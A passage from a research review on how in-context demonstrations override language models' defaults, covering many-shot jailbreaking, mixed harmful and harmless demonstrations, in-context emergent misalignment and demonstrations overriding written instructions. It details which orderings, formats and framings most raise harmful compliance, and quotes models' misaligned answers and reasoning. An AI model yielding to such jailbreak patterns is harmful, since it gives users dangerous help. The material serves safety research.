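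A rate of zero also doesn't prove that the model always refuses. The test used 130 requests, and a model that complied with 2% of such requests would still have about a 7% chance of refusing them all. A rate measured at only one number of demonstrations also doesn't show whether the curve is flat or the model is just far from the crossover point. Only tests at several numbers of demonstrations, preferably with log-probabilities, could show whether a developer has lowered the exponent or has raised the intercept far enough that 256 demonstrations make no visible difference.

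In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests involving cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. These figures don't isolate the effect of demonstrations, so they can't be used to work out how many demonstrations Astra withstands.

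In its summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but did slightly worse when the developer's instructions were harmful or when it had to continue a reply that someone else had begun. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic had described the second weakness as related to many-shot jailbreaking, since in both cases the model continues from words it did not write.

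These companies no longer depend on the model's refusals alone. OpenAI also uses classifiers and later detection of abuse. Anthropic argued in 2025 that many-shot attacks did not undermine its protection against the most serious harms, because that protection included safeguards separate from the model.

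## What the model takes a demonstration to show

A model can learn different things from the same hundred demonstrations. Suppose that in each one the assistant begins with the label "Answer:" and gives reckless advice about money. The model might copy only the format and start its next reply with that label. It might learn a narrow rule, giving reckless advice about money and sensible advice about everything else. Or it might adopt a broad character, an adviser who is careless about medicine and diving too. How many demonstrations it takes to override a default depends on which of these changes researchers look for. It also depends on which demonstrations they count, because some may add nothing to the effect or even reduce it.

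### Harmless examples among the harmful ones

From the demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak, a model could learn to help with everything, or it could learn something specific about harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated these possibilities by mixing exchanges in which the assistant helped with a harmful request and exchanges in which it helped with an ordinary one. They compared three hypotheses:

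- **Total count:** only the total number of exchanges matters, because every one shows the assistant complying.
- **Harmful count:** only the harmful exchanges matter, because the model would have answered the ordinary requests anyway.
- **Joint count:** both kinds matter. Harmless exchanges could amplify the effect by making the model more cooperative in general, or dilute it by reinforcing the model's usual character.

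They tested four open models with safety training: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3.1 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, normally with the harmless ones first, and a harmful request came after them. They took 1,404 test requests from three public sets and ran each with two random selections of demonstrations. A classifier identified refusals, and every other reply counted as compliance, which is a loose standard. Without any demonstrations, Llama complied with 33.8% of the requests, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery, using other requests and a different judge, found at most 5% of the same model's replies inappropriate.

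Dai and Patel varied the share of harmful exchanges from zero to 100% in prompts of 4 to 128 demonstrations. With prompt size fixed, compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, Gemma and OLMo, whereas the total-count hypothesis predicts that it would stay level. This held whether the harmless requests were ordinary chat, requests that touched on sensitive subjects, or rewrites that kept the sentence structure of a harmful request, such as instructions for building a PC instead of a bomb. These models were therefore responding to the harmfulness of the demonstrated request rather than to its topic or wording.

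The paper rejects the total-count hypothesis for all four models, but the evidence from GPT-OSS is thin because that model barely responded to the demonstrations. When the harmless examples were rewrites, its compliance didn't vary significantly with the harmful share at any prompt size.

To find out whether harmless exchanges have any effect of their own, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones and fitted a logistic regression:

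log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b is the number of harmless ones. The coefficient β₂ is zero if only harmful demonstrations affect compliance, positive if harmless ones amplify their effect and negative if they dilute it. The last column of the table gives, for each coefficient, the factor by which 32 harmless demonstrations would multiply the odds of compliance.

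| Model | Compliance without demonstrations | β₂ | Factor for 32 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

In Gemma, 32 harmless demonstrations would halve the odds of compliance, lowering a compliance rate of 50% to 33%. The slight amplification in GPT-OSS is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. In Llama, the dilution can reverse the effect of the harmful examples. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama's compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations, although all 64 exchanges showed the assistant complying.

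Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary exchanges strengthen the model's picture of itself as a helpful and harmless assistant. On the simplest Bayesian account, such exchanges should have almost no effect, because the usual assistant and one that helps with anything would both answer an ordinary question. Harmless examples could also weaken the harmful ones without the model inferring anything about its character. If the model averages information over all its demonstrations, as in Anil and colleagues' simplified attention head, the harmless examples take up part of the average. Neither explanation accounts for the lack of dilution in OLMo.

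### Training stage and order

OLMo's developers release checkpoints from different stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could see when this insensitivity to harmless examples appeared. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 32 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of harmful compliance by 38%. It was −0.011 after direct preference optimisation and −0.012 after the final stage of reinforcement learning, and neither value differs significantly from zero. Reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but did not change the effect of harmless examples on it.

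Earlier results on safety training concerned how many harmful demonstrations a model withstands. Here, further training also seems to have changed which demonstrations influence the model. The paper's abstract calls preference optimisation the critical stage, but the experiment used one model and one sequence of training, so it can't show whether other safety training after the first stage would have had the same effect.

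The order of the demonstrations also affected compliance. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Moving the harmful ones from the beginning to the end raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS, order changed compliance by only one or two points.

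When 16 of 64 demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if the harmful ones came last and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. It complied with 22% when given no demonstrations, so the same 16 examples can have a large effect or almost none, depending on their order. Putting the harmful examples last helped less when there were many of them. With 48, Gemma complied slightly more often when the two kinds alternated, probably because some harmful examples were then close to the final request anyway.

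### Copying a format without complying

Dai and Patel also compared the model's compliance with its copying of a surface format. Every demonstrated reply began with the neutral label "Answer:" in one version and with a phrase agreeing to help in another. They checked how often the model's replies to harmful requests began the same way.

Llama copied the neutral label in 86% to 92% of its replies, whatever the mixture of demonstrations. Its compliance with harmful requests, measured without the label, varied much more. Compared with the rate without demonstrations, compliance fell by 10.5 points when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and rose by 7 points when half were and by 17 when three quarters were. With an even mixture, 86.9% of Llama's refusals carried the label, so the demonstrations had overridden its default format without overriding its refusal.

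Gemma showed the reverse pattern. Its compliance rose by 34 to 42 points, but at most 2.9% of its replies began with the neutral label. It opened with the agreeing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies and 0.1% of its refusals. Gemma seems to drop the demonstrated style entirely when it refuses, while Llama keeps the style and changes the content. Llama would therefore look far easier to override than Gemma if only format were measured, and harder if only compliance were.

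The format can also affect compliance itself. Starting the demonstrated replies with the agreeing phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, but lowered it by 19 to 23 in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest, without testing either idea, that the phrase made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the way it normally words a compliant reply.

### From narrow examples to unrelated questions

A model that has learned to comply with harmful requests has not necessarily acquired a harmful character. The clearest sign of a broad change in character is that the model answers innocent questions differently, even when they are unlike any in the demonstrations. Fine-tuning can cause such a change. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied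 insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, asserting, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When the team instead fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests, the models complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether demonstrations can do the same without any training. The researchers gave 11 models 16 examples in which an innocent question received bad medical advice, risky financial advice or a reckless recommendation for extreme sports. Each prompt ended with one of 48 open-ended questions, excluding any on the same subject as the examples. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. A coherent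 answer that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned.

A second version replaced the harmful advice in the examples with false answers to TruthfulQA questions, such as the claim that you can use people's true names to curse them. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for the nine models tested on both versions.

| Model | After 16 examples of bad advice | After 16 false statements |
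|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | about 4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

When these models had no examples in context, the judge flagged only one of their answers, in which Gemini 3 Pro suggested unfriendly but legal ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn. The judge was fairly reliable. On 136 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it agreed with one human rater 91% of the time and with another 93% of the time, and nearly all its errors were misaligned answers that it missed.

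Two examples could be enough to produce the effect. After reading that the colour red angers bulls and that people use only a small part of their brains, Gemini 3 Pro advised someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino. The rate of such answers rose between 2 and 32 false statements in both models the researchers tested, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and rose faster in Gemini. Even with 16 examples, though, Gemini 3 Pro answered acceptably about three times in four, so by the crossover measure its default had not been overridden. Two examples looked sufficient only because the test was so sensitive, and these small numbers don't mean that a model's character is easier to override than its refusals.

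Mixing in true statements weakened the effect, much as harmless exchanges did in Llama and Gemma. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time when all the examples were false, 7.9% when three quarters were, and 1.6% when half were. The smaller number of false examples would not by itself explain most of this drop.

#### Model size and reasoning

Afonin and colleagues made nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The larger model had a higher rate of misaligned answers in five, a lower rate in one and no clear difference in three. These counts overstate the evidence that larger models are more susceptible, because the researchers counted a difference whenever the confidence intervals didn't overlap. In three of the five cases, the smaller Qwen model gave no misaligned answers. Their method gives a rate of zero an interval of zero width, so a rate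 of about 1% in the larger model counted as a difference. Google and xAI also don't disclose the sizes of the Gemini and Grok models.

Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models. With reasoning switched on, the rate after false statements rose from 1.8% to 4.5% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12.8% to 15.9% in Gemini 3 Flash, but both differences could be due to chance. The separate reasoning versions of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Next were clearly worse than the ordinary versions after false statements, though not after bad advice.

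#### Why insecure code had no effect

An earlier study found no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code in its prompt, although fine-tuning on such code had produced it. Afonin and colleagues also got a null result when they put 64 such examples in the prompts of two Gemini and two Qwen models. The same number of examples of bad advice had produced misalignment in three of the four. They attribute the difference to format, since the insecure-code examples were mostly code and the test questions called for prose. Qwen3 Max, for example, answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a program.

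The null result with GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that demonstrations cannot change a model's character. Afonin and colleagues did not try bad advice on GPT-4o, so whether it would have responded to that is also unknown. Format matters in fine-tuning too, as Betley and colleagues found when their fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to questions that asked for a reply in a code-like format. A mismatch in format between the examples and the answer only weakened the effect of 6,000 training examples, but it may completely hide the effect of 256 demonstrations.

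#### Putting safety or context first

Afonin and colleagues propose that the model's tendency to give safe answers conflicts with its tendency to follow the pattern in its context. If so, an instruction to prioritise one over the other should change the result. To test this, they put a short instruction at the start of the prompt, before 16 false statements.

| Model | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
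|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The results match the prediction except in Grok 4, where telling the model to prioritise the context made no difference. They are only moderate evidence for the proposed conflict, though, because any model that follows instructions should become safer when told to be safe. They do show that the same 16 examples can produce misaligned answers at very different rates, depending on how the prompt tells the model to use them.

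### Inferred character or copied pattern

These results have two main interpretations. On the inferred-character reading, the model treats demonstrations as evidence about who is answering. Marks and colleagues propose this in their persona selection model: the model learned many characters in pre-training, and a few bad answers make the unpleasant ones more likely, along with all their other traits. On the pattern-copying reading, the model identifies what the earlier answers have in common and continues it, with no change in the character it represents. Both readings can explain misaligned answers to unrelated questions, because "give a false or reckless answer" is a pattern that applies to almost anything. They lead to different predictions about which examples should work best and how much the source of the examples should matter.

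The differences between types of falsehood favour the view that models infer a character from the examples. After examples of conspiracy theories, 32.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were misaligned, compared with 3.1% after logical falsehoods such as the claim that not all positive numbers are positive. The figures for Grok 4 were 12.7% and zero. If the models were only learning to answer falsely, the logical falsehoods should be at least as clear an example as the conspiracy theories. Inferring a character could explain the difference, because conspiracy theorists are a familiar type of person, unlike people who deny that positive numbers are positive. However, Afonin and colleagues warn that the categories have fuzzy boundaries. The logical falsehoods may also suggest a pattern that the models have no chance to continue when answering open-ended questions.

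The models' written reasoning, by contrast, suggests that they continue the pattern deliberately and can still tell safe advice from unsafe. In a sample of 264 reasoning traces that led to misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness, and "pattern" was the second most frequent word after the researchers removed common words. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrote that a safety warning would break the pattern of incorrect answers, then told an untrained diver that nothing bad would happen. However, a model playing a reckless character might produce similar reasoning, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused an answer.

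#### The same answers in different settings

A more direct test keeps the bad answers fixed and changes what the prompt presents them as. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, using sets of eight pieces of harmful advice. When the advice appeared as the assistant's replies, 30.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned after financial advice and 32.3% after sports advice. When the same words appeared as excerpts from documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime.

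A follow-up with one set of financial advice tried further ways of presenting it.

| Presentation of the eight harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by the assistant | 37.5% |
| Excerpts from documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of the assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
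| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

These results rule out the crudest form of each reading. The negative examples had the same question-and-answer format as the demonstrations, so the model was not repeating whatever pattern was in its context. A log of the assistant's own bad replies should be strong evidence about its character, but it had little effect without a request to continue. Documents by someone else had the largest effect once the prompt asked the model to imitate them. The content also mattered, because asking the model to continue from safe documents never produced misaligned answers.

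Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompt must both contain harmful behaviour and invite the model to continue it. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain this, since demonstrations that end with an empty space for the assistant's reply may work as an implicit instruction to continue.

The source of the examples mattered more for Grok 4.1 than for Gemini. When asked to continue the pattern, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the harmful financial advice appeared in the assistant's earlier turns, but only 1.0% if the same advice appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini's rates were 52.4% and 44.8%. Grok's behaviour fits the idea that a model learns about the assistant from what the assistant has said, while Gemini followed the requested pattern almost regardless of its source.

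The character reading also predicts that a description of the character should be able to replace examples. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a description of a misaligned character produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in the finance version, compared with 41.4% for eight demonstrations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar difference in four open models. An instruction to act evil gave an average evil score of 49.9 out of 100, compared with 17.5 for eight demonstrations of evil answers. Examples may therefore be a less efficient way to specify a character than a short description, though a description also instructs the model to behave that way.

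#### Evidence from fine-tuning

Some of the best evidence for inferred character comes from fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment when the user in the examples had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class, because the same code no longer suggested bad intent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthens. Amplifying a single feature in a normal model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

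Other fine-tuning results suggest that learning a narrow rule can be partly separated from learning a broad character. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how far it spread to others. In most cases, the rates of unsafe answers in the trained field and in other fields rose together so regularly that the rate for medical questions predicted the rate for questions about home repairs. But training only a model's last few layers reduced the spread while preserving most of the narrow behaviour.

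Demonstrations may not work in the same way as fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code behaved worse on prompts whose internal representations were closer to those of the fine-tuning data. Models given eight evil answers in the prompt did not show this trend. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is different from adopting an evil character. The comparison is less informative about demonstrations, because they measured distance from the fine-tuning data and not from the eight answers.

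Some evidence also suggests that models infer a character gradually from context. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a chat model reading text by another character gives each token a low probability at first, and the probabilities rise only as evidence against the usual assistant builds up. On balance, inferred character explains why the content of the examples matters so much, while pattern copying better explains the influence of format and of requests to continue. Both explanations could hold in the experiments with prompts, since a model could recognise a character and then continue it as a pattern.

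#### When more examples have less effect

Neither reading applies equally to all models. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5 after demonstrations, but they collected only about 32 answers per condition and could have missed a true rate as high as 9%. Several open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent effect, even with 128 demonstrations, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

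In Gemini 3.1 Pro, more examples sometimes had less effect. With one set of risky financial advice, the share of misaligned answers was 40.6% after two examples, 39.7% after eight, 27.4% after 16 and 7.8% after 64, as refusals became more common. With false statements, the rate rose from 3.3% after two examples to 17.2% after 16, then fell to 12.7% after 64. Liu and colleagues caution that with a single set, they can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their composition or the length of the prompt. A long run of reckless advice may look less like an assistant's ordinary behaviour and more like an attempt to manipulate the model.

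## Written instructions against demonstrated behaviour

Demonstrations often compete with a written instruction as well as with a trained default. Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models on 16 instructions, using scripted assistant replies that contradicted each one. None of the instructions asked for anything dangerous, so the demonstrations had to overcome an instruction rather than a trained refusal.

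### One trial

In one of the translation trials, the user's first message contains an instruction to translate every question in the conversation into Russian, followed by the question of who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The experimenters write the assistant's reply, which translates the question into French. More questions follow, each with a scripted French translation. After 1 to 50 such turns, the user asks how many teeth an adult has, and the model writes its own reply. Software detects the language of that reply, with Russian counted as following the instruction and French as following the pattern.

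The main experiment uses thirteen of the instructions. Five require a fixed phrase; for example, the model must answer "USA" to every question, although the scripted replies say "EU". The other eight require a full reply: a translation, code in a particular programming language, a casual or formal style, or an answer that mentions liking or disliking being helpful. Each model received each instruction 420 times, with 35 sets of questions at each of twelve turn counts. The user never repeats the instruction or objects to the scripted replies.

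### Crossover points

The instruction-following rate is the share of trials in which the model obeyed the instruction. The table gives the average rate across all twelve turn counts and the crossover point (the number of turns at which the rate fell to half or less).

| Model | Fixed phrases: average rate | Crossover | Full tasks: average rate | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none by 50 | 70% | 22 |
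| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
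| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

On fixed phrases, nine of the 13 models had switched from the written instruction to the demonstrated behaviour by the third contrary turn. Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the two Llama models did so much better than the rest, but they suggest two possible causes, Meta's training on system prompts and the way these models format a conversation.

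General ability doesn't explain the models' ranking on fixed phrases, which didn't correlate significantly with scores on GPQA (graduate-level science) or IFBench (following precise instructions). On full tasks, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of statistical significance with 13 models.

The crossover points are averages over several instructions, which a model may follow at very different rates. GPT-5.2 had the latest crossover on full tasks, at 43 turns, but four other models matched or exceeded its average rate of 57%. Its rate must therefore have been not far above half for most of those 43 turns. That would happen if it obeyed some instructions at almost any length and others hardly at all.

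### Instructions that agree with training

Some of the instructions matched what a model would normally say. In one pair, the model was told to answer every question with "I love being helpful" while the scripted replies said "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. Another pair used the claims that the earth is round and that it is flat. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 32% for "love" and 18% for "hate", and 33% for the round earth and 23% for the flat earth.

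Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for much of this gap. Averaged over twelve turn counts, it followed instructions that matched its training in 87% of trials and instructions that contradicted its training in 6%. If obedience never rises as contrary turns accumulate, Opus must have crossed over by the second turn when the instructions contradicted its training, and no earlier than turn 31 when they matched it. Its overall crossover of 16 turns therefore describes neither case.

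Agreement with training had less consistent effects on full tasks. When models had to express a liking or dislike for helpfulness in answers about coffee or the seasons, GPT-5.2 followed the "liking" instruction 48 percentage points more often than the "dislike" one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 36 points more often. The gap for Opus was one point. Five models followed the "dislike" instruction more often, including Kimi K2, which did so by 51 points. Across models, the gap averaged 12 points on the fixed phrases but only 4 on these tasks, so trained values clearly matter for some models but are a poor guide to how any given model will behave.

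### Varied replies

Eleven of the 13 models obeyed more often on full tasks than on fixed phrases. Unlike fixed phrases, full tasks require the model to take the question into account, and the replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller tested these two differences separately on three models. In the classification test, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities" while every scripted reply said "economics", so it had to read the question but write only one word. In the random-facts test, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals while the scripted replies were about geography, or the other way round.

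| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write facts about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write facts about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Full tasks (average) | 38% | 57% | 70% |

In Gemma and GPT-5.2, classification gave rates close to those for fixed phrases, while random facts did at least as well as full tasks. Variety therefore helped these two models, and engagement with the question added little. Llama 3.3's rates on random facts were 51% and 73%, well below the ceiling, although the paper treats the model as uninformative because it was close to the ceiling on both tests. Varied replies made the instruction easier to override in Llama, and both Llama models did worse on full tasks than on fixed phrases in the main experiment.

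Camassa and Shiller suggest that identical one-word replies trigger the attention heads that copy repeated text, and that varied sentences give these heads less to copy. The earlier finding that disabling such heads did little harm in larger models doesn't rule this out, because those prompts contained ordinary tasks rather than one phrase repeated up to 50 times. But a copying explanation also has to account for the Llama models, which resisted repeated phrases best.

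### Reasoning

Two models could also reason in writing before they answered, which made them much more likely to obey.

| Model | Fixed phrases: average rate | Crossover | Full tasks: average rate | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 17% | 2 | 57% | 43 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 64% | none by 50 | 92% | none by 50 |
| Hermes 4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
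| Hermes 4 70B with reasoning | 68% | 31 | 60% | 22 |

The paper's figures for GPT-5.2 on fixed phrases are inconsistent. For the version without reasoning, this comparison of reasoning modes gives 17% and a crossover at two turns, but the main results give 10% and one turn. The tables for self-prediction and the variety tests also give 10%. For the version with reasoning, a comparison of temperatures gives 53%, not 64%. Reasoning helped considerably whichever figures are used, but the exact crossover on fixed phrases is uncertain.

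Reasoning did not protect models from giving misaligned answers in the experiments by Afonin and colleagues, possibly because most of the prompts contained no instruction for the model to refer back to.

Three of Hermes's reasoning traces show how it could still fail. In one, after 43 French translations, it noticed the conflict but concluded that the user had probably meant French. In another, the instruction was to say "I hate being helpful", but Hermes inferred from eight cheerful replies that the assistant's programming ruled out negative statements. In the third, it correctly concluded that it should answer "USA" but then answered "EU". The first two failures are mistaken inferences about the user and the assistant, while the third looks more like copying that the reasoning did not prevent.

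### Explaining the scripted replies

If contrary replies work as evidence about how the assistant behaves, telling the model that someone else wrote them should weaken their effect. Camassa and Shiller tested this on six models with the "USA" instruction. In added text, they told each model that the user had hardcoded the assistant's replies, that the hardcoding would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to follow the instruction.

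| Model | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

GPT-5.2's rate is 73% in this table but 10% in the main results. This test used a temperature of 1, but elsewhere in the study temperature changed the other models' rates by at most 15 points. A more likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.2 was reasoning in this test.

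The explanation helped five models but nearly halved Llama's rate, from near 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's drop to noise, since they ran only 15 trials for each number of turns. That is hard to believe, because chance would almost never produce so large a drop, even in a single group of 15. The explanation mentions the contrary phrase and says that the assistant's replies are forced, and Llama may have treated the forcing as still in effect. Telling the other models that the replies were not their own only partly protected them, whereas an ideal reasoner would have ignored the scripted replies altogether.

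### Training stages

Camassa and Shiller also tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each of its three stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model followed the fixed-phrase instructions 43% of the time after one contrary turn and 0% after three. Direct preference optimisation raised the rate after one turn to 85%, but it still fell to zero by 16 turns. On full tasks, the same stage raised the rate after one turn from 30% to 94% and moved the crossover from one turn to three. The final stage, reinforcement learning, brought no further improvement.

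Preference optimisation was also the stage at which harmless examples stopped affecting OLMo's refusals in Dai and Patel's experiment. Here it strengthened the instruction's effect, but the effect still did not last long. Safety training similarly delayed many-shot jailbreaking without preventing it.

### Whether models can predict what they will do

In another version of the fixed-phrase trials, the models had to predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Their predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but they followed the pattern in 73% of these trials, so always predicting the pattern would have been right that often.

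In most of the errors, a model obeyed after predicting that it would not. The models predicted they would obey in 14% of trials and obeyed in 27%. Llama 3.3 70B also predicted 14% but obeyed in 93%, so its predictions were wrong in four out of five trials.

Asking models to predict their answers also changed how often they obeyed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. Gemma 3 12B predicted its answer correctly in 99.9% of trials, which included both obedience and disobedience. That could be accurate self-knowledge, but the model may also have just followed the prediction it had written.

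### When a written rule outweighs experience

Models can also hold too firmly to written statements. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models play 80 games of rock–paper–scissors, choosing before each game whether to face Sam or Alex. For the first 40 games, choosing the weaker player, say Sam, gave a 70% chance of winning and a 15% chance of losing. For the last 40, Alex was the weaker player. Some prompts included the rule that Sam was not very good at the game, which was true only for the first 40 games.

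All four models adapted more slowly when they had received the rule. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted better. Reasoning had a limited effect overall, and the effect differed between models.

Some persistence would be reasonable even without a rule. If the odds swapped, a player who kept choosing Sam, assumed that skill never changes and gave every game equal weight would need all 40 later games to cancel out the first 40. The rule's effect therefore has to be measured against prompts without a rule, and that comparison shows that the one-sentence rule made the models less responsive to the results of their own choices.

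GPT-5.2 stopped following a written instruction after one or two contrary replies in one study but kept following a written rule through dozens of losses in the other. A tendency to repeat the assistant's earlier behaviour could explain both results. In the game, a model that follows the rule from the start builds up a long run of turns in which it chooses Sam, as the rule recommends. In Camassa and Shiller's trials, the earlier turns demonstrate the opposite of the instruction. This explanation is an inference, and it depends on the models having seen their own earlier choices. The two studies also differ in other ways. The rule described an opponent rather than giving a command, and the evidence against it came from game results rather than earlier replies.

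### One sentence against a redefinition

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested whether a one-sentence instruction could override a word's usual meaning. The instruction told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, for example "letter" as "mouse". The model then had to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substituted word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

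The researchers then inserted an unrelated sentence between the redefinition and the test. The table shows shortened examples.

| Redefinition | Sentence that followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs. | The redefinition held. |
| "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs. | The preference flipped back to "mouse". |
| "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs. | The preference flipped from "mouse" to "letter". |
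| "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs. | The preference for "mouse" weakened but did not flip. |

When an instruction redefined a word, a single sentence using the word in its ordinary sense could undo the instruction. The same sentences had almost no effect when there was no redefinition. The pattern was similar under four other wordings of the instruction, which the researchers tried on 56 of the pairs.

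The result comes from one fairly small model, and the test did not quite match the instruction. The prompt told the model how to interpret a word, but the researchers measured which word it would write. The model could have interpreted the word as instructed and still been more likely to write the usual one. The sentence also came from the user's side of the prompt, so the model was not obviously wrong to treat it as a clue to what the user meant. The study does show that the effect of a demonstration can depend on the instruction before it, which matters for modelling the two together.

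### Whether an instruction only changes the prior odds

The simplest way to bring instructions into the Bayesian account is to treat them like activation steering, as a fixed amount added to the log prior odds. What follows is an inference from Bigelow and colleagues' equation, which they fitted to steering and not to instructions. Let i be the strength of the instruction and d the strength of the default, with d positive when the default favours the instructed reply and negative when it favours the demonstrated one. After n contrary turns,

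log odds of the demonstrated reply = −(i + d) + g n^(1−α)

and the crossover point is

n\* = ((i + d) / g)^(1/(1−α))

As before, g is the evidence in the first contrary turn, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each later turn decreases. The next table uses invented values, with i = 4 and g = 1.

| Default | i + d | Crossover if α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
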